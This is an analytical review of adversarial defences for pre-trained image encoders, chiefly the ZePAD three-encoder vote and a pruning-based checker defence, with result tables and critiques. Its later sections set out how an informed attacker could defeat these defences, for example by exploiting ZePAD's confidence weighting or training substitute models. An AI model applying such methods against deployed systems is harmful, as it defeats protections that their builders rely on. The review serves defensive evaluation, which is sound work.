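A February 2026 paper, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, describes ZePAD, a system that combines three encoders, each with its own classifier. Two are public encoders trained by different self-supervised methods, and the builder adversarially fine-tunes both. The builder trains the third on clean pictures from their own dataset.

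ZePAD gives more influence to the branches that are more confident. If m is the highest probability that a branch assigns to any class, its weight in the vote is proportional to

c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

A branch with 90% confidence therefore gets about six times the weight of one with 50%. The clean branch should be most confident on ordinary pictures, and the adversarially trained branches on attacked ones.

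The main tests used the faint universal pattern by Zhou and colleagues, which changes each pixel by at most 10 brightness steps. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over 11 types of encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10.

| Task | Undefended public encoder | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34% / 22.41% | 93.57% / 78.27% |
| STL10 | 82.63% / 52.03% | 82.51% / 73.13% |
| Animal photographs | 88.52% / 54.22% | 98.14% / 88.46% |
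| Traffic signs | 79.18% / 17.22% | 94.51% / 74.93% |
| House numbers | 66.41% / 13.11% | 94.59% / 86.97% |

The claim of "zero sacrifice" roughly holds for these averages but not for every encoder. ZePAD lowered ordinary accuracy for 4 of the 11 encoder types on CIFAR-10, by up to 3.83 points, and for 6 of the 11 on STL10. In another test, which seems to use pairs of public encoders as the baseline, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell for all ten pairs, by an average of 1.94 points.

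ZePAD's large gains in ordinary accuracy on other tasks may reflect a weak baseline. The undefended model appears to be a public encoder with only a new classifier, while ZePAD includes an encoder trained on images from the new task. For a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet, with STL10 as the new task, the undefended accuracy is 66.14% in the results table but 81.99% in the introduction, for what looks like the same setting. ZePAD scored 82.07%, a gain of about 16 points over the first figure and 0.08 points over the second.

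A separate test measured how much combining different encoders contributes. For one encoder on animal photographs, robust accuracy was 35.46% without a defence, 59.40% with three encoders and no adversarial training, and 74.71% with the full system. Combining encoders therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. This supports using a vote, at least against an attacker who doesn't try to fool every member.

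ZePAD took about a third longer than one encoder to classify a batch of pictures and used 2.3 times as much memory. The builder also has to train three encoders, two of them adversarially. The authors argue that a builder with several tasks can make up for this overhead by reusing the same encoders, but reuse weakens the protection. Robust accuracy on house numbers was 59.47% with encoders tuned on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.97% with encoders tuned on house numbers.

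### When the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker can counter pixel deletion by deleting random pixels during the search for an altered picture, so that the picture still fools the model when some pixels are missing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this countermeasure but do not report its success rate.

They saw no clear countermeasure to feature-distance retraining, because an attacker without the builder's training pictures can't reproduce the retrained model. But an approximate copy might be enough. Huang and Chen fooled models in Android apps by retraining the same public models on pictures they had collected themselves. An attacker could also collect pictures similar to the builder's, use them to apply feature-distance retraining, Renofeation or ReMoS to the public model, and compute the attack on the resulting copy. The copy might still be a poor match, especially for Renofeation,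 which starts from different random weights each time. Chin and colleagues tested only attacks computed on the original public model, and the ReMoS paper also assumes that the attacker works from that model.

Wu and colleagues did test attackers who knew about their defence. The table gives the success rates on faces.

| What the attacker knows | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
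| Nothing about the defence | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| The method, but not how much of each layer the builder removed | 10.1% | 40.0% |
| The exact checkers | 26.2% | 80.1% |

The team concludes that the defence remains robust. That is reasonable for targeted attacks, but untargeted attacks succeed 80.1% of the time, which removes most of the defence's advantage over the earlier ones. Even the 40.0% may depend on a secret that is easy to guess, because the team found that the pruning ratios vary little and that more than half of the checkers can share the same ones.

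The informed attackers seem to have targeted a single checker, and fooling five chosen at random should be harder. If the chances of fooling each checker were independent, an attack that fools one 80.1% of the time would fool all five 33% of the time. But the checkers share many weights, so a picture that fools one may be more likely to fool another. An attacker could also optimise the picture against many checkers at once.

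The ZePAD paper describes a test as white-box, but the attacker had only the original versions of the two public encoders and knew what data they were trained on. The attacker did not have the adversarially trained versions or the private encoder, and did not try to exploit the confidence rule. Robust accuracy averaged 80.05% on CIFAR-10 and 52.35% on a 20-class selection from ImageNet.

That rule may be the easiest part to attack. The builder gives the clean branch no adversarial training, and attacks can make ordinary networks very confident in a wrong label. Suppose the clean branch is 99% confident in a wrong label, while the other two each give the correct label a probability of 60%. The formula gives the fooled branch 73% of the total weight and the others 14% each, so the combined prediction is wrong by a wide margin. An outside attacker would need a good substitute for the private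 encoder to do this, but the builder has all three encoders and could run the attack before relying on the defence.
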